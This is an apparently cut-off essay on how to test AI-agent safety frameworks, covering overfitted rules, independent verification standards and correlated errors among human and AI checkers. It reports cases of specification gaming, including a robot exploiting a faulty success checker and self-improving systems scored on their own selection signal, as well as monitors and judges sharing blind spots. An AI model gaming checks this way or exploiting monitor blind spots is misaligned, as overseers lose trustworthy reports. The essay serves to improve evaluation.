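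The comparison with twelve rules tuned on 40 incidents is only an analogy. Nobody chose the rules by minimising a squared error, and the incidents aren't independent, so we can't conclude that the rules will do 1.30/0.70 times worse on new ones. The count of twelve may be too high, because any programmer could have written a rule like "Never write a password into the code" without reading a single incident, so that rule wasn't tuned on them. It may also be too low, because the team may have tried 60 wordings before settling on 12. The direction of the error does carry over, though. The more choices a team makes to suit the same few incidents, the more its score on those incidents overstates how well the rules will do on new ones.

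Choosing among finished versions has a similar effect. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when somebody scores one version of a system, then scores 99 alternatives that are no better, and adopts each alternative that beats the best score so far. On average, they adopt 4.2 alternatives, and the final score exceeds the first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the scoring noise. If that standard deviation is 2 points, the apparent improvement is about 5 points, but the expected improvement on an independent test is zero. The calculation assumes that the scoring errors are independent. If the coding team scored every draft of its rules on the same 40 incidents, the drafts would have some errors in common and the inflation would be smaller.

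### Whether evidence can support a theory built from it

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether evidence used to build a theory can also support it. John Worrall holds that this depends on how the theorist used the evidence, not on when it was discovered. He calls evidence *use-novel* if the theorist didn't use it to construct the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure in 1915, with no adjustable quantity that he could have set to match it, so this old fact is strong evidence for the theory. Worrall contrasts this with the claim that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them, which fits every fossil found, but only because its defenders add each one to their account of what God created.

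Worrall grants that evidence used in this way can support some conclusions. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of a particular lamp's light, so a physicist calculates it from a measured interference pattern. The measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength if the wave theory is true, but it isn't further evidence for the theory. Similarly, if pattern-matching monitors are a sensible protection, the team's 40 incidents may show which password formats its monitor should detect, but they don't show that such monitors are sensible.

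Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) give a statistical reason for caring about prediction. They compare two scientists, Annie, who fits a curve to all the data, and Penny, who fits hers to part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Penny's success is a sign that she hasn't overfitted, whereas Annie's good fit might come from overfitting. But if we know that Annie used a sound rule for penalising extra parameters, her curve may be as good as Penny's, or better, since she had more data to work with. In the regression example, the right penalty is *2ps²/n*, or 0.60. Adding it to the fitted error of 0.70 gives the correct expected error, 1.30, without any new outcomes.

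Colin Howson denied that using evidence to build a hypothesis in itself affects how well the evidence supports it. He measured support with Bayes' rule, which doesn't include how the theorist arrived at the hypothesis. Simple cases favour his view. If someone draws 100 tickets from an urn, finds 30 black ones and concludes that roughly 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, they have built the hypothesis from the evidence, and the evidence supports it very well.

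Howson also had to answer an objection that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. If a scientist is already certain of a fact, its probability is 1 under every theory, so under Bayes' rule it can't support any of them. Howson replied that we should ask how much the fact would support a theory for someone who had the rest of the scientist's knowledge but not that fact. Critics answered that this is often hard to make sense of, because without the fact the theory might never have existed. The coding team's rules are such a case, since nobody would have written most of them without the 40 incidents.

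For a safety framework, the three positions differ less than the dispute suggests. If the team was always going to revise its rules until they covered the 40 incidents, the rules would cover them whether or not the approach prevents damage, and Howson's own calculation gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hitchcock and Sober would trust Annie's curve if they could see how she chose it. But teams rarely keep their discarded drafts, so an outsider can't work out the penalty, and doesn't need to if the framework is tested on fresh incidents.

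### When a test at home can be demanding

If the manager only wants to know whether the rules work in her own company, the home system is the right place to test them, and results from a hospital or a bank would be less relevant. The simplest improvement is to freeze the rules on a set date and count only incidents that happen afterwards, which correspond to the fresh outcomes in the regression formula. This removes the advantage of writing the rules with the test incidents already known, though it can't show how the rules would work on another system.

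Medicine has a stronger design for a single case, the *n-of-1 trial*. One patient switches between a drug and a placebo several times in random order, and neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which. The coding team could divide 20 weeks into ten pairs and toss a coin to decide which week of each pair has the rules switched on. If the rules made no difference, the week with the rules would have less damage in all ten pairs about 0.1% of the time, and in at least nine pairs about 1% of the time. Serious damage is rare enough that most pairs would tie at zero, so the team would need to count something more common, such as files restored from backup. Programmers might also learn careful habits from the rules and keep them when the rules are off, which would hide part of the effect.

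The system a framework was designed for can also be harder to protect than most. An agent that reads messages from strangers all day receives far more attempts to mislead it than one that edits code for a small team. Rules that protect the message-reading agent have a fair chance of protecting the coding agent against the same kind of attempt, but success on the coding agent is little evidence that the rules would protect the message-reading agent.

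### Designers' studies compared with everyone else's

Forensic psychiatry allows a direct comparison between tests by a tool's designers and tests by others. Clinicians use scoring tools to judge whether a patient or prisoner is likely to become violent or commit another offence. A meta-analysis of nine widely used tools covered 104 samples, with 30,165 people in total, found by searching the literature from 1966 to 2011. In 12 of the samples, a designer of the tool was also an author of the study.

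The measure was the *diagnostic odds ratio*: the odds that the tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool scores 1. Studies by a tool's own designers had a pooled ratio of 6.22 (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26), against 3.08 for independent studies (2.45 to 3.88). The designers' ratio is about twice as high, but that doesn't mean twice as many correct predictions. If a tool flags half of the people who never offend, it flags 86% of those who do at a ratio of 6.22, and 75% at a ratio of 3.08.

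Bias is only one possible explanation for the gap. Designers may train the raters better and follow the manual more closely, in which case their figures show how well the tool works when it is used properly. They may leave poor results unpublished. Or they may test the tool on the kind of people they built it for, and the gap would then come from the tool working better on those people than on others.

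The data don't show which it is. Prospective design, agreement between raters and raters' training did not explain the gap, but training was reported for only about a third of the samples. After adjusting for type of offence, age and the share of people who were white, the estimated gap was at least as large, but so uncertain that it was no longer statistically significant. The result also depends on who counts as flagged. The main analysis included people at moderate risk, and when only those at high risk were counted, the evidence for a gap was no longer clear.

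The creators of two of the tools had re-analysed the studies of their own instruments and concluded that it made no difference who did the testing, but they reported no statistical test of that conclusion. These figures are a good reason to expect lower scores when outsiders do the testing, but no one could use them to calculate how much to discount an AI framework's score.

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured an *area under the curve* of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives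 0.5. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Refitting the model to local patients could change the area under the curve, but moving the alert threshold can't, because that measure already covers every threshold.

The drop may be due more to the choice of measure than to overfitting. When the Michigan group also counted scores from up to three hours after sepsis had begun, the area under the curve rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figure. By then, doctors may already have ordered the tests and drugs that push the score up. Epic's figure could therefore be accurate but of little use to a hospital, which needs the warning in advance. Testing at a second site can reveal a poorly chosen measure as well as overfitting.

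### AI systems scored on the signal that shaped them

Some AI systems now do automatically what the coding team did by hand. They rewrite their own prompts, tools or training, score the result and keep the changes that score better. Chen and colleagues examined papers collected up to October 2026 to see how researchers evaluate such systems. Of the 90 studies that described their own system as recursively self-improving, eight based their headline result entirely on the *development signal*, the score used to decide which changes to keep. Another 21 based it partly on that signal, bringing the total to 32% of the 90 studies.

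Only 54 of the 90 papers (60%) reported a test on tasks that had not been used to select changes, settings or the final version. Another 14 also used their evaluation tasks to choose what to report, for instance by picking the version with the best score.

The full audit's percentages are probably too favourable. An AI assistant coded the studies first, and a person then coded a random sample of them without seeing its answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. In the 29 sampled studies that counted, 45% used the development signal for at least part of the headline result, and 41% reported a test on unused tasks. The sample is small and includes some studies that present self-improvement only as a motivation.

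Chen and colleagues also collected cases where the researchers had reported both kinds of score:

- The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that evolves its own scaffold (the program around the language model), went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it evolved on. The frozen result then gained 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points on two other sets of programming tasks.
- In a study called RRSI, the version without safeguards against overfitting had the highest score of all on the tasks used for evolution, 92.8. On unfamiliar tasks, it stayed within a point of the system that had never evolved.
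- ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart traces, kept lowering its error on the feedback set over three rounds. Its successive gains on seven outside tests shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38, and three of the tests got worse in the last round.
- In Athanor, researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates. For 19 of them, the score that had made them look best was higher than the average of later runs.

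The improvement in the first case was partly real, because some of the 42.4-point gain on the home tasks carried over to tasks the system hadn't seen. The tests differ in difficulty, so it would be wrong to calculate what share of the gain carried over.

Setting some tasks aside doesn't guarantee a good test either. One robotics project accepted a change only after it passed trials on fresh scenes and on a separate task, yet the robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object drew a sphere around the object, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The trials on fresh scenes used the same faulty program, so they didn't expose the problem.

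The audit covers what researchers report in papers that use a particular label, mostly papers about performance, so its figures can't show how many safety frameworks have the same weakness. But rules that people revise after every failed check go through the same selection process, usually without a record of how many versions they tried.

### One user, outside experts and an outside benchmark

A test of a framework on its own system is narrowest when the designer is the only user. In *Co-Ontogeny by Archetypal Scaffolding*, Ouilhet Olmos (2026) studied his own use of Alicia, a personal AI agent he had designed, as both investigator and sole participant. The framework concerns relationships between people and AI agents rather than safety, but the paper's thorough records make the difficulty of such a test clear.

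The agent worked in six named modes and logged which one it used in each interaction. Two of them, Beatrice and Muse, accounted for 85% of the 181 interactions logged over a month. Ouilhet Olmos concludes that the partnership was about witnessing the user's growth, not helping with tasks. But none of the six modes was for routine tasks, so the log could hardly have supported the opposite conclusion. The paper also lists the dominance of Beatrice as a failure, because two modes meant for warnings and difficult feelings were no longer being used. The same pattern is therefore both the main finding and the clearest fault, and we can't tell from one person's records which reading is better.

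Ouilhet Olmos says most of this himself. He calls the study an existence proof and a source of hypotheses, and he plans a study of several participants, to be run by other people. He also names results that would count against his theory, such as users in other pairs never adopting the agent's way of putting things. A single case can be good evidence as an existence proof. This one shows that such a partnership can happen once, with a user who designed it and wanted it to work.

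Trying a second system and asking outsiders both improve a test, but how much they add depends on how they are done. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents interview questions and a grading scheme for outside assessors to use in examining how an organisation builds an AI system. The team tried them on a private company's tool for tagging documents and then on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. What they learned from the tagging tool shaped the grading scheme and exposed gaps in the questions, which they fixed before starting on the housing tool, so the housing tool is the better test.

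The researchers didn't work for either organisation, but they were applying their own framework. They found believable problems, such as a tool that nobody had asked for. They didn't collect the data, performance figures or documents that the scheme needs to grade outcomes, so half of it was untested.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six practitioners, who gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. The practitioners mostly thought the framework would be easy to use, but none of them had used it. Their criticisms may be more useful than their approval because they identify systems to try next. One practitioner said the framework was less suitable for general-purpose AI, and several said some stages would need changing for companies that buy a model from someone else. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory.

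*Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for the risks that companies face from open-source software, which the researchers built from interviews with 15 practitioners. Three experts from other companies then each picked a serious incident from their own experience and analysed it with the framework's categories. This is a better test than a presentation, because the cases were new to the designers. It was still easy to pass, because the experts chose the incidents and knew how they had ended, and nearly any incident has some outside threat and some internal weakness. Asking the experts to use the framework to forecast an incident that was still unfolding would have been a harder test.

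With an outside benchmark, nobody involved in the framework chooses the test cases. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) drew on 321 sources to build a governance framework for teams of AI agents. They condensed part of it into a procedure of about 5,200 characters and placed it in front of the tasks in CHI-Bench, 75 healthcare administration tasks that other researchers had written.

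The procedure's effect varied by model and task. On requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance, it raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 24% to 40%, and those of two other vendors' models from 12% to 32%. It made almost no difference on some equally advanced models, and in the other two kinds of task it sometimes made results worse. Weaker models got no reliable benefit. For them, a single sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved worked better than the procedure, raising successes from 2 of 20 tasks to 4. The samples are small, with at most 25 tasks in each comparison and one attempt at each, and the results measure completed work rather than avoided harm. They are still more informative than another month without incidents on the system the framework was designed for, because they show where the framework stops helping.

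Johnson and Naimi then replaced the general procedure with a separate definition of "done" for each task, based on the case's own policy and published standards and written without access to the answer key. Success on advance approvals rose to 68%. This may be a better form of governance. But once researchers have studied a benchmark's tasks and written guidance for each one, the benchmark is somewhat like a system the framework was designed for, so the next test needs tasks that nobody has prepared for.

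### Choosing a second system

A second system adds little if it shares everything that made the first one easy. The code review assistant in Tetteh and colleagues' study had a different description from their own tool, but the same prompt still supplied the principles it was supposed to discover. A useful second system differs in something the framework might depend on. For the coding team, there are several candidates:

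| Second system | What stays the same | What a failure could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Another code base in the same company | The agent, the monitor and the staff | The rules depend on the first code base's folders and file formats |
| The same code base with another company's model | The code and the staff | The rules depend on how one model follows instructions |
| A similar agent at another company | The rules and the type of work | The rules need the original team's unwritten knowledge |
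| An agent that answers customers' emails | The written rules, where they apply | The rules omit risks that the coding agent never faced |

If a test changes everything about the system at once and the framework still works, the evidence for wider use is strong, but if the framework fails, nobody knows which change was responsible. Changing one thing at a time makes failures easier to explain but requires testing more systems. The model seems a sensible first thing to change, since Johnson and Naimi's procedure helped some advanced models considerably and others hardly at all. For the health-records agent described earlier, whose developers credit its structured outputs and limited range of actions, the obvious second system to test is an agent with neither.

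The new system must also differ from the original in a way that matters to the claim. A team that says its rules work for any coding agent needs to test them on other coding agents, and a success with customer emails would be a bonus. The failures that the rules address must occur often enough in the new system for a test to detect a change. Nobody should have consulted that system while writing the rules. If the first measure of harm could be at fault, as it was with the robot and the sphere, the test should use a different one.

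Almost any framework will need some local adjustments, such as new folder names, but these need a limit. If the second company rewrites eight of the 12 rules after seeing its own incidents, it has built a new framework and tested it on the system it was designed for. The team can avoid this by listing the permitted changes in advance and setting aside some of the second company's incidents for the final test.

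One further success rules out little. A framework that fails on half of the systems where people might want to use it would still pass on one randomly chosen system half the time. Five successes in a row would make that failure rate implausible, since they would happen only about 3% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% with similar confidence takes 29 successes in a row. These figures assume random selection, but teams usually try the framework where a friendly colleague gives them access. A team that can test only two or three more systems would learn more by first writing down where it expects the framework to fail, then testing it just short of that point.

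## What makes a verification independent

An *independent verification* is a check whose result doesn't depend on the maker's interests, choices or mistakes. The coding team's manager wants someone outside the team to check the 12 rules. She could ask a programmer from another team, the company's security department, a paid consultancy, or a university group with no stake in the company. None of them wrote the rules, but some are much further removed from the team than others. Even if the consultancy had no part in the team's choices, it may want to be hired again. The university group may still overlook exactly what the team overlooked.

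### Three kinds of independence

The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, the engineering association IEEE's standard for checking software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts (IEEE, 2005). The current edition, published in August 2025, also covers whole systems and hardware (IEEE, 2025).

*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in building the product, work out for themselves what problem it should solve, and use their own test tools. It guards against errors that the builders are too close to the product to notice. If both groups have to share a tool, such as an expensive simulator, the checkers test it first, because a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the product. An outsider who only reran the coding team's monitor would not be technically independent. NASA reports that problems with the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station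 turned up well into operation, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both spacecraft, and that new tools and perspectives reveal more problems.

*Managerial independence* means the checkers belong to a separate organisation, decide what to test and how, and report to the developers and the program's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. It guards against developers who steer the checkers away from a weak spot or hold back a bad result.

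*Financial independence* means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise a late project can divert the checking money to other work. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies study of Shuttle software, gives an example of managerial independence without financial independence. The safety and quality office at Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director instead of the Shuttle program, but the program supplied part of the office's funding.

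IEEE describes five common arrangements. In the strictest, called classical, an outside organisation does the checking and has all three kinds of independence. The US Navy did this for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. Internal checking, by colleagues who preferably did not build the product, compromises all three. Embedded checkers work alongside the developers, attend the same reviews and mainly confirm that everyone followed the procedures.

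Experts can disagree about how independent an arrangement is. When one main contractor manages both the developers and a separate company of checkers, IEEE credits the checkers with full technical and financial independence because they have their own staff and a separate budget. The National Academies call the checkers' technical and managerial independence incomplete because the checkers take direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers.

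### Degrees of independence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* defines SIL 2 as a probability of less than one in 100 that the function fails when needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

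The stricter the level, the further removed the assessor has to be from the people who did the work. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, from a company that sells such assessments, reproduces the requirements:

| Level | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
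| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | |

An independent person is probably required to guard against people approving their own work. An independent department probably also guards against pressure from a shared manager who needs the project finished, and an independent organisation against habits and loyalties that the departments have in common. The independent organisation need not be another company. Omron, which makes industrial controls, cites a note in the standard that lets a company use an internal group whose management and resources are separate from the developers', though the assessors' employer then still profits when the product passes.

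The standard also separates kinds of checking that people often confuse. As The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains, *verification* checks whether each phase of the work met its requirements, and *validation* checks whether the finished system meets its written safety requirements. An *audit* examines whether people follow the safety procedures and whether the procedures suit their purpose. A *functional safety assessment*, the check that the table applies to, judges whether the system will reliably reduce the risk as much as it needs to, so the assessors must also consider whether the written requirements are complete and sufficient.

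The coding team's month of logs is closest to validation because the monitor compared the agent's behaviour with 12 written rules. A fully independent consultancy could repeat that comparison without considering whether the company needs more rules.

### Who controls the test

Four questions help show whether a check is independent in practice, regardless of the organisation chart. They apply equally to audits of AI companies.

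A verification's independence depends partly on who chooses the test. IEEE gives this choice to the checkers, but only where managerial independence is complete. If the coding team picks 30 logs and sends them to the consultancy, the logs could all come from days when little happened, even if the consultants' tools and finances are independent.

*Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a small comparison of six ways to have a language model extract obligations from a regulator's guidelines. The comparison used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of extracted items that were right with the share of 12 expected items that the model found. A method that guided the model with candidate obligations scored 0.64, and a single unguided pass scored 0.43.

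The scoring rule gave credit for matching the right section of the source, which the guided method was designed to preserve. Without that credit, the guided method fell to 0.29 and the single pass stayed at 0.43. Huang and colleagues don't claim that the revised rule is correct, since they kept a threshold set for the original. But an outsider who reran the original scoring program would have confirmed the original ranking.

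The independence of a verification depends partly on who supplied the data. In a typical functional safety assessment, according to Lundteigen, one or two people prepare for a few days, visit for a day or two, and spot-check documents that the project produced. They can find a contradiction between two documents more easily than a false figure that appears in both. Huang and colleagues saw the same weakness in three small software systems with checks meant to catch wrong records, corrupted files and unusable maps. Even with every check switched on, each system reported success in a case where the record it trusted was wrong.

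Independence also depends on who may publish the result. IEEE requires that checkers be able to report to the program's managers without restriction, but that requirement doesn't give anyone outside the program a right to see the findings. If the coding team hires five laboratories to test an ineffective framework, and each independently has a 50% chance of passing it, there is a 97% chance that the team will receive at least one favourable report. A team that may choose which reports to release could then publish only the favourable ones.

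The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model does well on all four aspects of independence. The researchers designed the test, chose the measure, used their own hospital's records and published a result that Epic disputed.

### Twenty-seven programs and the same hard cases

A checker can satisfy all of this and still make the same mistakes as the maker. For reused software, IEEE suggests writing a second version and comparing the two. The 2004 edition acknowledges that an error in one version can hide a similar error in the other, but adds that the chance of two independent sources producing similar errors "should be small or unlikely". Nancy Leveson, a co-author of the STPA handbook, and John Knight had tested that assumption in 1986.

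Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

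The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight versions failed at once on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with more than 99% confidence.

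Some programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that other versions had failed on the same inputs through quite different mistakes, because those inputs were difficult for several parts of the program. They thought minor changes, such as using different programming languages, would not have helped much.

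The programmers were students and the task was a single program, so the factor of ten may not hold for other work. But the experiment does show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent.

### Calculating what a second checker adds

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how such overlap arises. They wrote about programs failing on inputs, but the same mathematics applies to checkers missing faults. Let *m(x)* be the probability that a randomly chosen checker misses fault *x*. For that fault, two separately chosen checkers both miss it with probability *m(x)²*. Averaged over all the faults, this gives

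*probability that both miss = (mean of m)² + variance of m*

The variance measures how much the faults differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so two checkers chosen this way can't do better than they would if they missed faults independently, and they do worse whenever some faults are harder than others.

If every checker misses the same 10% of faults and catches the rest, the probability of missing a fault has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09 across faults. Two checkers then both miss 0.1² + 0.09 = 10% of the faults, the same as one checker. Multiplying their miss rates would wrongly give 1%.

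The table compares three cases in which each checker misses 10% of faults on average. The last column is for the manager, who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the framework has no serious fault. Its figures hold if a sound framework always passes and a faulty one has a single fault drawn from the same pool.

| How hard the faults are | Two checkers both miss | Three all miss | Manager's confidence after two passes |
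|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard, each with a 10% chance of being missed | 1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| A fifth have a 40% chance, the rest 2.5% | 3.25% | 1.3% | 97% |
| A tenth escape everyone, the rest no one | 10% | 10% | 91% |

In the middle row, a fault that the first checker misses has an 80% chance of being one of the hard ones. The second checker therefore misses 32.5% of the faults that the first one missed, compared with 10% of all faults.

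Agreement between checkers can also hide how much they have missed. Inspectors sometimes estimate the total number of faults by multiplying the two checkers' counts and dividing by the number that both found, as biologists do when they estimate fish populations by catching and marking fish. Suppose there are 1,000 faults of the mixed kind in the middle row. Each checker finds about 900, and about 832 are on both lists. The method estimates that five or six faults remain unfound, but about 32 do. It assumes that the checkers miss faults independently, so it underestimates the number remaining when they tend to miss the same ones.

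The formula assumes that both checkers come from the same pool. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to checkers who use different methods. They replaced the variance with a covariance, which measures how far the faults that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative. If the coding team's monitor misses every password containing a space but finds all other breaches, and a human reader finds those passwords but misses other breaches when tired, the two together may miss fewer breaches than independence predicts. This is a reason to choose a second checker with different weaknesses, even if that checker is less accurate overall. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler for much the same purpose.

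### AI models as checkers

A team can quickly run ten AI checkers, but if all ten are the same model, the result is close to the worst case in the table. The model tends to miss the same breaches each time, so the extra runs correct only its random errors.

Different models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

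*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Models judging other models gave higher scores to those that resembled them. The overlap also grew as models became more capable. The study predates the models now in use. If the trend has continued, a second opinion from another leading model adds less today than it did then, though anyone relying on one should measure the overlap for the task at hand.

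A judge is most similar to the model it evaluates when it grades its own output. Such judges often favour their own answers, which could be because of bias or because the answers are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Much of the preference was justified, since models that answer well also tend to judge well. The harmful preference was concentrated in problems the judge had itself got wrong, and on those problems stronger models favoured their own wrong answers more. Having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the effect.

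This is a reason for the coding team not to build the agent and the monitor on the same model. If the model doesn't treat an access token in a test file as a password, the agent will write one there and the monitor won't flag it. Models from different companies can also miss the same problems, as when Hadley's panel flagged none of the abstracts retracted for fraud.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, divide a check into a claim, a computer-run test of it, and a verdict. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is right for the test it ran, but not that the test fairly represents the claim. If two AI systems misread the claim in the same way, they will agree, so their agreement does not show that they read it correctly.

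One example includes the claim that the largest value of *x·e⁻ˣ*, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. An AI system recognised the ambiguity and tested both readings with three mathematical tools. Two refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while the third was inconclusive on both. Only the person who made the claim could say which reading they meant.

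The three tools work on different principles, but one AI wrote the input for all of them. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that it could still make the same misreading three times, and that an auditor sharing the builder's training "may share its blind spots". They propose repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer. They did not run the audit on their example, so the paper does not show how much it would catch.

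Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit of self-improving AI systems supports the human option, because its third reader nearly always sided with the person over the AI assistant.

The coding team could estimate the overlap between two AI monitors by running both on the 50 planted breaches. If each monitor misses 10 and their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the same breaches. If both miss the same seven, the pair misses 14% of the breaches instead of 4%, and the team can read those seven logs to learn what kind of breach a third checker needs to catch. Somebody who wrote neither monitor should plant the breaches.

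### A hidden test set with an outside owner

Huang and colleagues propose three sets of cases to address several of these problems. A public set lets developers confirm that old faults haven't returned. A reviewer outside the development team owns a second, hidden set. New incidents from real use stay in a third set until someone decides what the right outcome would have been.

The hidden set is useful only until it influences the framework. Once a hidden case has been used to repair the framework, Huang and colleagues move that case to the public material, and the next evaluation needs fresh cases. They would also record which version of the cases, the model and the scoring rule produced each result. If the scoring rule changes, evaluators have to rescore a fixed set of old outputs, because an apparent improvement might come entirely from the new rule.

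Having an outside reviewer hold a hidden set of test cases would stop the coding team from choosing the test or fitting its rules to the cases. This is still a proposal; Huang and colleagues wrote the test cases for their own experiments and say that these were not an independently hidden set. An outside reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the team. If the reviewer collects cases from the incident reports that the team read, or has a language model write them, the hidden set can omit the same dangers as the team's 12 rules. Cases drawn from later incidents reduce this problem, since neither the team nor the reviewer invented them.

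Even if the reviewer never reveals a case, a team could submit many versions and keep the one that scores highest. The reviewer should therefore allow few submissions and reserve some cases for a final evaluation.

### When a less independent check is worth having

In the radar experiment, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and that two versions picked at random both failed on about 13, compared with fewer than one if failures were independent. Comparing two versions would still have exposed at least 98% of an average version's failures.

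Dependent checks are particularly good at catching slips, such as a mistyped file path or a test that someone forgot to run, because even two programmers with the same training are unlikely to make the same typing error in the same line. Huang and colleagues caught such a fault in an internal trial run, where their measure of success counted some runs that had reported failure, and they corrected it before the main experiment. They also wrote a separate program to re-examine all 2,160 results, and its output matched the original every time. Both programs came from the same AI-assisted workflow, so the match is good evidence against a coding slip but weaker evidence that the definition of success was sensible.

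Insiders also know things that an outsider would need months to learn. A colleague may know that a folder named "temp" holds the only copy of a customer's data, so that person would object if the agent emptied it, but a consultant would see nothing wrong. IEEE lists access to staff who know the system as the benefit of internal checking. Distance also causes delay, and the US Air Force told the National Academies that the further its checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. For most teams, it makes sense to have colleagues remove the obvious faults first and spend the outsider's limited time on what remains.

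In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that varied evidence does not always confirm a claim more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind, although scientists usually assume it does. Exceptions can arise when nobody knows how reliable the sources are.

In a simple version of their model, a check is either reliable, and always right, or unreliable, in which case it returns "pass" at random, whatever the truth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a check is reliable, and that an unreliable one passes anything 20% of the time. The manager starts at 50% on whether the framework works and sees two passes:

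- If both come from the same check, a working framework had a 23.2% chance of this result and a useless one 3.2%. The likelihood ratio is 7.25, and her confidence rises to 88%.
- If they come from two separate checks, the chances were 13.0% and 2.6%. The ratio is about 5.1, and her confidence rises to 84%.

Two passes from the same check are stronger evidence than two passes from separate checks, because an unreliable check would rarely pass the framework twice. The second pass is therefore evidence that the check is reliable, which makes the first pass more credible too. When the passes come from separate checks, each pass is weaker evidence that the other check is reliable.

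In this version, repeating one check is better than running two separate checks only if the odds that a check is reliable, plus twice the chance that an unreliable check passes, add up to less than 1. Here the sum is 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65, so repeating is better. Self-tests of safety frameworks rarely meet that condition, because a poor one passes nearly everything. If an unreliable check passes 90% of the time, two passes from one check raise the manager's confidence to 57%, while two from separate checks raise it to 62%.

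The result also depends on unreliable checks making fresh random errors each time. François Claveau pointed out in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased in a constant direction, and that varied evidence regains its advantage if they are. In the first example, if an unreliable check always repeated its first answer, a second pass from it would add nothing, and the manager would be 69% confident instead of 88%. Two separate checks would still make her 84% confident if their biases were unrelated. Claveau also found that when sources are partly dependent, making them slightly more independent doesn't always strengthen the confirmation.

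Whether the manager should repeat a check or find a different one depends on how the check fails. A tired programmer who overlooks a line at random may well catch it on a second reading, but a monitor that doesn't recognise a password format will miss passwords in that format every time.

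## What committed artefacts and reruns can show

Suppose the coding team tells its manager that the framework passed a test that ineffective frameworks rarely pass. She still doesn't know whether the team chose the pass rule before or after seeing the result, or how many other tests it ran. The team can help answer both questions by publishing *committed artefacts*, which are files fixed in a public record so that anyone can detect later changes. Other people can also use the files to rerun the test.

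### Hashes, commitments and salts

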